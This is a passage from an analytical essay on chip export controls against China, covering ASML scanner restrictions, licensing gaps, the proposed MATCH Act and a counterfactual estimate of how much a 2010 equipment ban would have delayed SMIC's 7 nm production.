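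Sales rose again in 2024, after the Dutch rule was in force, because it covered the NXT:2000i and later models but not the older NXT:1980Di, which AI Futures Project treats as capable of making 7 nm chips. The United States barred sales of the older model to Chinese fabs it classed as advanced, but other Chinese fabs could still buy it. According to IO+, Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. If all were immersion scanners at about $65 million each, that would be about 200 machines. The true number is probably lower, since fabs also buy cheaper dry scanners, but perhaps half of China's immersion scanners arrived after the Dutch restrictions began.

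The EUV ban gave buyers no such opening. SMIC had ordered only one machine, in 2018, and nobody was selling used ones.

### Loose licensing and allied gaps

After the October 2022 rule, Applied Materials and Lam Research sold less in China for almost three quarters, and then sales jumped in the third quarter of 2023. Fuller blames the jump more on American officials than on stockpiling. A source close to the toolmakers told him that the Commerce Department was approving licences widely, with little regard for its own technical standards. Another source, apparently thinking of etching, said that industry insiders had written some of the standards so that they covered no existing machine. Fuller thinks the original American standard for immersion scanners fits that description too.

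He concludes that SMIC could make the Mate 60 Pro's processor as a "direct result of loose licensing". That is too strong if he means only the licences approved after October 2022, because SMIC was already making 7 nm chips by then. Licences granted earlier could have helped more. Officials approved about $42 billion of sales to SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, mostly after it went on the Entity List, according to figures a congressional committee released in 2021. Suppliers rarely ship everything a licence allows, and much of what was approved was for older production. But equipment approved for 28 nm or 14 nm production could still be used to make 7 nm chips.

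McGuire, who helped write the controls, puts more of the blame on the allies. The United States now bars all American tools from advanced Chinese fabs, including ordinary ones that those fabs could use for older chips. The Netherlands and Japan withhold only certain advanced tools from those fabs. The United States has also cut off most Chinese toolmakers from American components, while the allies restrict only parts specially designed for controlled machines.

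American and allied controls differ most in servicing. American companies stopped all repairs and remote support at advanced Chinese fabs after October 2022, while allied companies still had staff on site at SMIC and Huawei fabs in November 2025, according to McGuire. He says SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm production line, has grown and improved its yield with allied tools and maintenance despite losing all American supplies. Tom's Hardware credits N+3 to machines bought before 2022 and some Chinese ones, but McGuire's account suggests that this leaves out the Dutch and Japanese contribution.

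### Have the controls worked?

McGuire says the controls are working, "but not well enough". His best evidence is that China cannot make 5 nm chips and that SMIC would be more advanced if it could buy freely. He wants America's allies to match its rules, and would end their exemptions from its extraterritorial controls until they do.

Others think the policy has failed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the chip controls "a failure" in May 2025, saying they had given Chinese rivals a market that Nvidia used to dominate. Nvidia had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but Chinese companies have gained. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are set to dominate the country's market for AI server chips. Hart reports that revenue at another Chinese designer, Biren, rose almost twentyfold in the first half of 2026,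 to $184 million.

These sales show that Chinese designers have customers, but not how good their chips are, because buyers can't easily get Nvidia's best ones. Huang is probably right that the ban on finished chips gave Chinese designers a protected market. But those designers now compete for SMIC's limited capacity, which suggests that the tool controls are limiting production. If SMIC had been free to buy EUV scanners and American tools since 2019, Huawei could have supplied that market much faster and with better chips.

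The evidence fits McGuire's view better than Huang's, at least for manufacturing. SMIC has kept improving but has fallen from about two generations behind the leaders in late 2019 to three in late 2025. The EUV restriction, which held completely, had more effect than the restriction on immersion scanners, which governments drew narrowly and announced months ahead. But the EUV restriction might have had much less effect if SMIC had not been able to support itself by selling older chips, or much more if SMIC had lost its immersion scanners too. Both restrictions applied to the same company, so their effects can't be separated exactly.

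### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, aims to close the gap on immersion scanners. At a minimum, it would deny China all immersion scanners and the machines that etch deep holes at very low temperatures, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Michael Baumgartner's office. It would also strictly limit supplies and technical support for every fab run by SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. IO+ reports that if the allies did not adopt matching controls within 150 days, the Commerce Department could claim authority over their machines because the machines contain American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that a law would be much harder for a president to reverse than the present rules.

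Lawmakers narrowed the bill in mid-April but kept the nationwide ban on immersion scanners, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026). The March 2026 draft had called on allies to refuse all licences to service machines at the listed fabs, and the Senate sponsors also wanted to end servicing. But an amendment that the US House of Representatives (2026) published in June asked allies only to require a licence for such work, so each government could go on approving it.

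The Dutch government objects even to a milder version. In November its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). China still provides about 20 percent of ASML's revenue (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). IO+ reports that, under decrees adopted this year, Beijing can heavily punish a foreign company that breaks a contract to obey another country's sanctions, so ASML might have to violate either American or Chinese rules.

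By early December the act was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December. *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. But Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the defence bill a senior House Republican released on 8 December includes it. McGuire told them that this version is softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China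 can now buy. Both houses still have to pass the defence bill, and the president has to sign it.

### Would ending service help China?

IO+ reports that critics of the act fear a service ban would lead Chinese engineers to dismantle and copy ASML's scanners. Chinese fabs have more than 300 of these machines, so they can spare a few. But they could already try to copy them, and a ban would mainly remove their fear of losing ASML's help if they were caught. Taking a scanner apart also would not show them how Zeiss polishes the lenses.

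How long the remaining scanners would keep working matters more. Since the American withdrawal of October 2022, SMIC has had to maintain its American etching, deposition and inspection machines without their makers. It has still expanded its 7 nm production and introduced N+3, so its engineers have evidently learned to keep complex machines running, or have found others who can. This experience partly tests McGuire's view that China probably could not run the scanners without ASML.

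Scanners may well be harder to maintain, because they need constant calibration and parts that only ASML and its suppliers make. SMIC also had allied engineers on site throughout. So if ASML stopped servicing the scanners, China's output of advanced chips would probably fall within a year or two, but the American example gives little reason to expect a sudden stop.

### What carries over to 2010

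Fujian Jinhua may be the closest real case to an early ban. The state-backed company was preparing to open a memory-chip fab when the United States put it on the Entity List in October 2018. Engineers from the American toolmakers left, and UMC, the Taiwanese foundry developing Jinhua's technology, stopped work. McGuire says Jinhua nearly went out of business. SMIC survived being put on the list two years later because it had working production lines, experienced engineers and other products to sell.

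SMIC in 2010 was somewhere between the two. It had 65 nm lines and paying customers, so a ban would not have closed it. But it had hardly any machines and little experience at 45 nm and below, much like Fujian Jinhua. This suggests even the early US-only package could have badly disrupted SMIC's next process, at least until Japanese suppliers filled the gaps. Fujian Jinhua is an imperfect comparison because it also faced American criminal charges for stealing trade secrets and lost its foreign partner.

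Stockpiling would have been a smaller problem in 2010. Chinese chipmakers recently spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines in little over two years, while SMIC's capital budget in 2010 was below $1 billion. Licensing would probably have been just as loose, because the same department would have handled the applications under pressure from the same companies, and it was approving most sales to China at the time. A ban on servicing equipment would have hurt more than it would now, because SMIC was new to immersion scanners.

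SMIC's success without EUV shows that a fab can make more advanced chips than its scanners seem to allow. The tightest wiring in SMIC's N+3 process has a half-pitch about 0.4 times the smallest that an immersion scanner can print in one pass. If Chinese engineers could push dry scanners equally far, they would reach a half-pitch of about 24 nm, which is fine enough for the wiring of a 14 nm chip. Such a chip would be well beyond the 45 to 28 nm range suggested earlier for a ban on immersion scanners alone.

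Chinese chipmakers would have had a much harder time reaching SMIC's N+3 process if the full set of controls had been imposed a decade earlier. SMIC made N+3 with scanners that place patterns far more accurately than the dry scanners of 2010, and with American etching and deposition tools that those controls would have blocked. It had also practised with immersion scanners for more than a decade.

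If the controls had come a decade earlier, SMIC would also have had fewer customers for its advanced chips. Huawei pays for chips with a low yield because it can't have them made at TSMC or buy Nvidia's best. In 2010 a Chinese phone maker could buy a better and cheaper processor from Qualcomm or MediaTek, and would have kept doing so under a ban on tools alone. Without buyers willing to pay for extra exposures and ruined wafers, SMIC might have stayed at 45 nm for years, even if its engineers could have done better.

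## How long a delay is plausible, and how can such an estimate be tested?

A complete ban on chipmaking machines around 2010 would probably have held China back, but the cases so far don't show for how long, and we can't observe how the 2010s would have gone without ASML's scanners. Political scientists have the same problem when they ask whether the First World War would have broken out if the archduke had survived. They have developed tests for judging how plausible such counterfactuals are, and these tests help show which parts of an estimate are credible.

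### How scholars judge a what-if

Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that, without an experiment, there are only two ways to check whether one event caused another. We can imagine that the first event didn't happen and ask what would have followed, or we can look for real cases that were similar except that the event didn't happen. With one case and several possible causes, we can't separate the causes statistically, so we have to add cases, real or imagined. China's chip industry is a single case. The Soviet embargo, Fujian Jinhua and the EUV ban are useful comparisons, but each differs from a 2010 ban in important ways, so we also have to imagine what such a ban would have done.

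Many historians distrust counterfactuals. According to *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015), E. H. Carr dismissed them as parlour games in which people choose the turning points and consequences that suit them. Estimates of the delay from earlier chip controls are open to this problem, because toolmakers and advocates of tighter rules prefer different accounts of the past.

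In 1996, Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for a good what-if, which Virmajoki (2020) discusses in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*. A what-if should state exactly what changes and what outcome it affects, make assumptions that could all hold at once, and rewrite as little history as possible. Its reasoning from cause to effect should fit established theory and established statistics, and it should imply something that we can check in the real world. Levy keeps the substance of these criteria and adds that a good what-if covers a short period, allows for later events that might push history back onto its old course, and stands up against rival what-ifs.

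### How much history would have to change?

The three early packages define what changes. The outcome must be defined just as precisely, so the main estimate below is for volume production of 7 nm chips in China, which has a known real date. Levy warns against making a scenario too detailed, because the probabilities of its steps multiply. Suppose a 2010 ban causes a long delay only if the allies enforce it, later governments keep it, smugglers fail, foreign engineers stay away and Chinese toolmakers make slow progress. If each condition has an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is only 33 percent.

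Levy prefers changes that nearly happened, such as the few more Florida votes that would have made Al Gore president. An option that leaders nearly chose can also qualify, but not one they rejected because they thought its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits.

The enforced two-generation limit does best on this test, followed by the US-only early package. The full early package needs three governments to change course at once, which brings it close to what Levy calls a miracle counterfactual, a scenario whose origin nobody has to explain. Such a scenario can still show how much Chinese chipmaking depended on imported machines, but not that Washington missed a realistic chance in 2010.

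AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) considers a much smaller change to history, with looser controls instead of earlier ones. It describes a scenario in which ASML delivered the EUV machine that SMIC had ordered in 2019. SMIC then buys many more, the Chinese government pays for a rapid expansion, and SMIC becomes the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Western companies invest less because they expect SMIC to drive down profits.

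The delivery is plausible, but SMIC reaching second place is less so. Samsung and Intel could both buy EUV machines and still fell well behind TSMC, so the machines alone would not have given SMIC a process that customers wanted. The scenario better supports the claim that SMIC would now be more advanced than it is.

### What else would have been different?

Fearon cares most about whether the imagined change would have brought other changes that also affect the outcome. Whether it could really have happened matters less to him. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the term cotenability for the requirement that the imagined change not bring such other changes. Fearon expects small causes, such as a single policy decision, to meet this requirement more easily than big ones, such as nationalism.

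The delay from the full early package is hard to estimate because imposing it would probably have taken a major crisis, perhaps over Taiwan, and the crisis would have had its own effects. Foreign chip companies might have left China and Taiwanese engineers might have stayed home, lengthening the delay. Beijing might also have invested heavily in toolmaking years earlier than it did, shortening the delay.

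Virmajoki illustrates a solution with his breakfast. Whether he would have eaten bread if there had been no oatmeal depends on why the oatmeal was missing. If his children had finished it, he would have eaten bread, but if nobody had gone shopping, there would have been no bread either. To isolate the effect of the missing oatmeal, we should imagine that someone simply removed it. The estimate below likewise removes the machines and leaves the rest of 2010 unchanged, so it measures the effect of a ban, not of the crisis that might have led to one.

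Assumptions can also contradict each other. The economic historian Robert Fogel tried to calculate how the American economy would have grown without railways, and supposed that cars might have been developed sooner in their place. Jon Elster objected that the technology behind cars would also have made railways possible.

The backfire argument has a similar weakness. Chinese toolmakers' recent progress owes a lot to foreign machines, parts and engineers, yet the argument assumes they would have worked faster once foreign machines were gone. A ban strict enough to make Chinese fabs desperate for domestic tools would have removed much of that help. We therefore can't assume that a strict ban would have given toolmakers as large a head start as a looser one might have.

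### Known patterns and long chains

An estimate also needs general patterns to connect the ban with its effects. Levy admits that the study of international relations has few firm laws, but he accepts narrower patterns that hold in a particular setting. Two such patterns are useful here, though both come from a handful of companies. SMIC stayed about four years behind TSMC for as long as it could buy the machines it needed, and Chinese toolmakers have advanced much more slowly in lithography than in etching. There is no equally steady pattern in how Chinese firms respond to a ban, since some studies found more innovation afterwards and others less.

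Confidence should fall as the chain of events gets longer. A prediction about SMIC's 28 nm production in 2015 deserves more trust than one about its 7 nm production in 2023, and a prediction about China's AI chips in 2026 deserves the least.

Later events can also cancel the effect of the original change. In 1965 the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku, and historians often cite the attack as a cause of American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along. SMIC might likewise have recovered from a ban through second-hand scanners, new recruits or a change in American policy. Washington lifted its ban on ZTE after three months and its restrictions on design software after little more than one month. A ban imposed in 2010 would have to have stayed in force under three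 presidents to affect SMIC's 7 nm phone processors.

Experts may overrate turning points in general. For *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) interviewed 15 specialists on China and read the work of many others. They sorted the specialists' views into four schools and estimated what probability each school would give to five possible futures. They then estimated the probabilities again under four changes to the past, such as keeping the United States out of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Almost all the resulting shifts in probability fell within the margin of error. If Taiwan had prepared its defences better, the estimated probability of Chinese military aggression within ten years would have fallen only from 39 to 32 percent for the school most worried about China.

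This was a pilot study, and none of the four changes concerned technology. The researchers also supplied the probabilities themselves, based on what the specialists had said and written. Even a better version would measure what experts believe, not what would have happened. But someone could repeat the exercise for chip controls to find out whether people who disagree about a 2010 ban really expect different results.

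### What analysts have said about timing

Although nobody seems to have modelled a 2010 cut-off, several people have said whether the real controls came too early or too late.

Rasser and Wolf argue that October 2022 was the right time for the controls, but they compare it mainly with a later date. They argue against waiting because forecasts of another country's technology become less reliable the further ahead they look, researchers might have found methods that need less computing, and Nvidia was about to sell a much better AI chip, the H100. A later ban might still have hurt China more, since the computing used to train the largest AI models was doubling about every ten months. Their reasons for not waiting don't help us judge a ban in 2010, when there was no such chip to withhold.

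In Noahpinion's interview *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, Miller also defends the decision not to wait longer before imposing controls. He says China was making impressive progress in parts of the industry with imported tools. He also doubts that the mere threat of controls would have deterred an attack on Taiwan, since the threat of sanctions had not stopped Russia from attacking Ukraine. But he advises against extending the controls to older technology, because China can more easily replace American tools there. This reasoning suggests that controls work best before a country has its own substitutes, which would favour an early start, though Miller does not draw that conclusion about 2010.

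Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in November 2023 that the United States was "so late" in controlling mature chips, which she defined as 28 nm and above. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Is Late to Export Controls for Legacy Chips*, she argued that China was using overcapacity to take market share from foundries that need the income from older chips to pay for new processes. Her complaint is mostly about which chips the controls cover. In 2010 every chip in volume production was made at a node above 28 nm, so her threshold would have covered the entire industry, which few governments would have agreed to.

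Dilan Yesilgöz-Zegerius, then a leading candidate for Dutch prime minister, told Bloomberg that it was "probably better" to have restricted ASML's immersion scanners earlier (Tom's Hardware, *ASML's China Export Sanctions Came Too Late, Contends Dutch Politician*). The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) calls the 2019 denial of EUV prescient but says that China exploited the loophole left for immersion scanners. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expect China's several hundred DUV machines to print millions of high-end chips this year. They later concluded in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (2026) that the controls slowed China but that older equipment is helping it narrow the gap in AI hardware.

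These criticisms support a more modest what-if, in which the Dutch government withholds immersion scanners along with EUV in 2019. Most of China's immersion scanners seem to have arrived after 2019, so a ban that year would have stopped much of the growth in China's 7 nm capacity. It would also have required the governments involved to change far less than a ban in 2010 would have. But it would have come too late to stop SMIC from learning to use the machines.

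Alan Estevez told The Wire China that export controls are "a time-based tool" that works only until China can make something as good. By that reasoning, starting early has a drawback. If China needs 15 years to replace a machine, a ban imposed in 2010 works until 2025, while one imposed in 2023 works until 2038. Most of the early ban's effective years would have passed before AI made advanced chips so important. However, the leading toolmakers would have kept improving their machines, and the allies could have withheld each new type in turn, as they did with EUV.

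Hindsight affects all these judgements. Levy notes that people who know how events turned out judge that outcome more probable than they would have beforehand. In 2010 nobody knew that SMIC would make 7 nm chips with immersion scanners, or that AI developers would want them.

### An illustrative estimate for the full early package

A simple formula can turn the arguments about lithography into a number of years:

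delay = year Chinese scanners arrive + years from there to 7 nm − head start − actual year of 7 nm chips

The head start is how many years sooner Chinese scanners would have arrived under a ban. The formula assumes that lithography is the slowest part of the work, that the ban holds, and that SMIC has too few imported scanners for volume production. It is only an illustration, because two of its four inputs are guesses.

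Chinese immersion scanners reached fabs for 28 nm trials in 2026. SMIC was making simple 7 nm mining chips by 2021, and its 7 nm phone processors appeared in 2023.

The time from a first immersion scanner to 7 nm production is much less certain. ASML and TSMC took about 11 years, from ASML's 2007 scanners to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. Chinese engineers could go faster because they know it can be done and roughly how. But in this scenario SMIC would not have spent a decade practising on imported scanners, so the ramp-up would be slower than the one it faces now.

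Just making a lithography machine reliable could take years. Miller points out that an EUV machine has hundreds of thousands of components, and that it would hardly ever run if each broke down once a year. At that rate, a machine with 100,000 components would stop about every five minutes. An immersion scanner is simpler, but its maker still has to find the weak parts by running it in a fab. In a UBS survey of Chinese chipmakers cited by DIIS's *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*, 97 percent expected Chinese toolmakers to break through in less critical equipment, but only 3 percent expected a breakthrough in critical equipment within three years.

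The head start is even harder to estimate. Chinese leaders treated the ZTE ban of 2018 as a turning point, and Chinese immersion scanners reached fabs eight years later. If the same effort had begun in 2010 and gone equally well, the scanners would have arrived in 2018 instead of 2026. The response might have been faster, because losing every foreign scanner would have put more pressure on fabs than the ZTE ban did.

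But the effort would probably have gone worse in 2010, when Chinese toolmakers had less money, fewer experienced engineers and hardly any ASML machines to study. Even in November 2023, Fuller found that China had made little progress in replacing critical foreign equipment. A head start of about four years seems a reasonable middle guess, but the ban could instead have set toolmakers back if it deprived them of parts they could not replace.

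The table shows the delay in years, using 2026 for the scanners and 2023 for 7 nm chips.

| Time from first Chinese scanner to 7 nm | No head start | Four-year head start | Eight-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| 5 years | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 years | 13 | 9 | 5 |

A negative number means that the ban would have helped China. The top row is not credible, because it leaves only two years for work that took ASML and its customers 11. In its right corner, China makes 7 nm chips with its own scanners in 2020, two years after TSMC made them with ASML's. With no head start, the bottom row puts Chinese production in 2036, which matches one of the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

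If we drop the top row and treat every ramp-up from five to ten years and every head start from zero to eight years as equally likely, the delay averages six and a half years and ranges from zero to 13. Results near either end are more likely than this calculation suggests, because the two inputs are linked. Good engineers and willing customers would lengthen the head start and also shorten the ramp-up.

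### Checking the estimate against other cases

The same method gives a delay for 28 nm chips, which depends on fewer events. If the current trials lead to volume production in two years, China will be making 28 nm chips with its own scanners in 2028. SMIC started making them with imported scanners in 2015, so the delay is 13 years, or nine with a four-year head start. But SMIC's 28 nm output was so small at first that a few scanners bought before the ban could have supported it. The nine-year delay would therefore apply to large-scale production, and the first chips might have been delayed only briefly.

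The EUV ban offers a separate check because it began before China had any EUV machines. If the dates expected in China are right, the country will make working chips with its own EUV scanner 9 to 11 years after the Dutch decision in 2019. AI Futures Project forecasts that China will reach commercial production 18 to 20 years after that decision.

If immersion scanners had taken equally long after a ban in 2010, China would have started making chips with its own scanners between 2019 and 2021, or between 2028 and 2030. SMIC was actually producing 28 nm chips in 2015, so the delay would have been 4 to 6 years, or 13 to 15 years. Immersion scanners are easier to build than EUV scanners, which favours the shorter delay, but China had more money and better toolmakers in 2019 than in 2010, which favours the longer one. The Chinese dates are also for first working chips, so they probably understate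 how long China's response would take.

### The assumptions that matter most

In the formula, the head start can change the estimate by eight years and the ramp-up by five. The exact dates matter less, since counting from the mining chips of 2021 instead of the phone processors of 2023 adds only two years to every figure in the table.

The assumption that the ban holds is outside the formula but matters even more. Suppose the ban is equally likely to hold, causing the average delay of six and a half years, or to leak badly, causing a delay of only one year. The expected delay then falls to less than four years. Fearon's and Levy's tests are useful here because they focus on the weakest step, which is the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments over many years.

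Starting the controls in 2012 instead of 2010 would have shortened the head start by up to two years, which would have made the delay longer. But it would also have given Chinese fabs two more years to buy immersion scanners, just as SMIC was learning to use them, and that would have reduced the delay. By the earlier rough estimate, five scanners could support 9,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. Scanners of that period placed patterns less accurately, so the real number would have been lower, but even a few thousand wafers a month would have given SMIC practice.

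The estimated effect also depends on which outcome is measured, because a ban can reduce output without much delaying the first chip. An issue brief from ICLE, an American centre for law and economics, cites an estimate that the actual controls held SMIC's 7 nm output to the "low tens of thousands" of wafers a month, instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned. The planned figure looks too high, since it would have put SMIC's 7 nm output in the same range as TSMC's. But if the controls cut output by even half, measuring only the date of the first phone processor would miss much of their effect.

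### If the allies had stayed out

Under the US-only early package, SMIC could have kept buying ASML's and Nikon's scanners. The delay would then have depended on how quickly other companies could replace American tools.

Rasser and Wolf's estimate of a few months covered only some of those tools, and replacing every American machine in a fab would have taken longer. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, American companies have most of the world market for several kinds of equipment, including machines for deposition, etching, wafer polishing and process control.

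A fab's engineers also need time to install a substitute machine and adjust hundreds of settings until the chips work again. If a Japanese company needed a year to adapt a tool and SMIC needed another one or two to get good chips from it, the first node affected would arrive two to three years late. Later nodes would be delayed less, because SMIC would develop them on Japanese tools from the start. SMIC's orders in 2010 were also small enough for foreign toolmakers to handle.

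Some of this delay would have overlapped with problems SMIC already had. It started 40 nm production about three years later than planned, even though it could buy American tools. If its engineers needed two more years to master the process, a machine that arrived one year late might have added little delay. CSIS reports that in July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and the Dutch toolmaker ASM International said Chinese chipmakers had bought machines faster than they could absorb them.

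A delay of up to three years at 40 or 28 nm is therefore plausible, shrinking to perhaps one year or nothing by 7 nm. These figures could be too low if the Japanese and Israeli substitutes for KLA's inspection machines were much worse. SMIC would then have had lower yields at every node, which would have raised its costs and reduced its output more than it delayed each node.

### If officials had enforced the two-generation limit

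SMIC was already close to two generations behind for most of the 2010s, so a strict limit would have delayed it mainly by making it buy its tools later. The table is based on the assumption that SMIC could have bought tools for a node as soon as the leading company was two nodes ahead, and could have started production one to two years after buying them.

| SMIC's node | Leader two nodes ahead | Possible start under the limit | Actual start | Delay |
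|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | 2012 (Intel, 22 nm) | 2013–2014 | 2012 | 1–2 years |
| 28 nm | 2014 (Intel, 14 nm) | 2015–2016 | 2015 | 0–1 year |
| 14 nm | 2018 (TSMC, 7 nm) | 2019–2020 | 2019 | 0–1 year |
| 7 nm, mining chips | 2022 (TSMC, 3 nm) | 2023–2024 | 2021 | 2–3 years |
| 7 nm, phone processors | 2022 (TSMC, 3 nm) | 2023–2024 | 2023 | 0–1 year |

The limit would have most affected the mining chips, which SMIC was making when the leaders were only one node ahead. But this depends on officials stopping SMIC from using older machines to make 7 nm chips. Since the same immersion scanners are used for several nodes, officials would have had to withhold etching, deposition and inspection tools, many of which had Japanese substitutes.

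The delays might also have built up. If SMIC had started 40 nm production two years late, its engineers would have had less experience when they turned to 28 nm. But hiring experienced engineers might have recovered some of the lost time, as it seems to have done at 14 nm. A total delay of zero to two years by 2023 seems more likely than a longer one.

### Evidence that would change these estimates

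Levy observes that forecasts eventually become historical what-ifs, and some of the inputs used here will soon have firmer values. If Chinese fabs are making 28 nm chips in volume with Chinese scanners by 2028, the two-year ramp-up assumed for that node will look about right. If they reach 7 nm with such scanners by 2031, the table's five-year row will look more plausible than its ten-year row. Even then, SMIC will have benefited from its experience with imported machines, so the same step would probably have taken longer after a 2010 ban.

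China's EUV project will give better evidence about the head start. Commercial production by 2030 would suggest that China can replace a completely banned machine in about 11 years, which would greatly weaken the case for a long delay after 2010. If the project is still struggling in the late 2030s, the argument that controls backfire will have failed its most important test.

SMIC's purchase orders or ASML's delivery lists would show how many immersion scanners were in China in 2010 and 2012, and SMIC's engineers could say whether they were waiting for machines or for a working process. If SMIC had no scanners when the ban began, even a ban of a few years could have kept it from starting 28 nm production.
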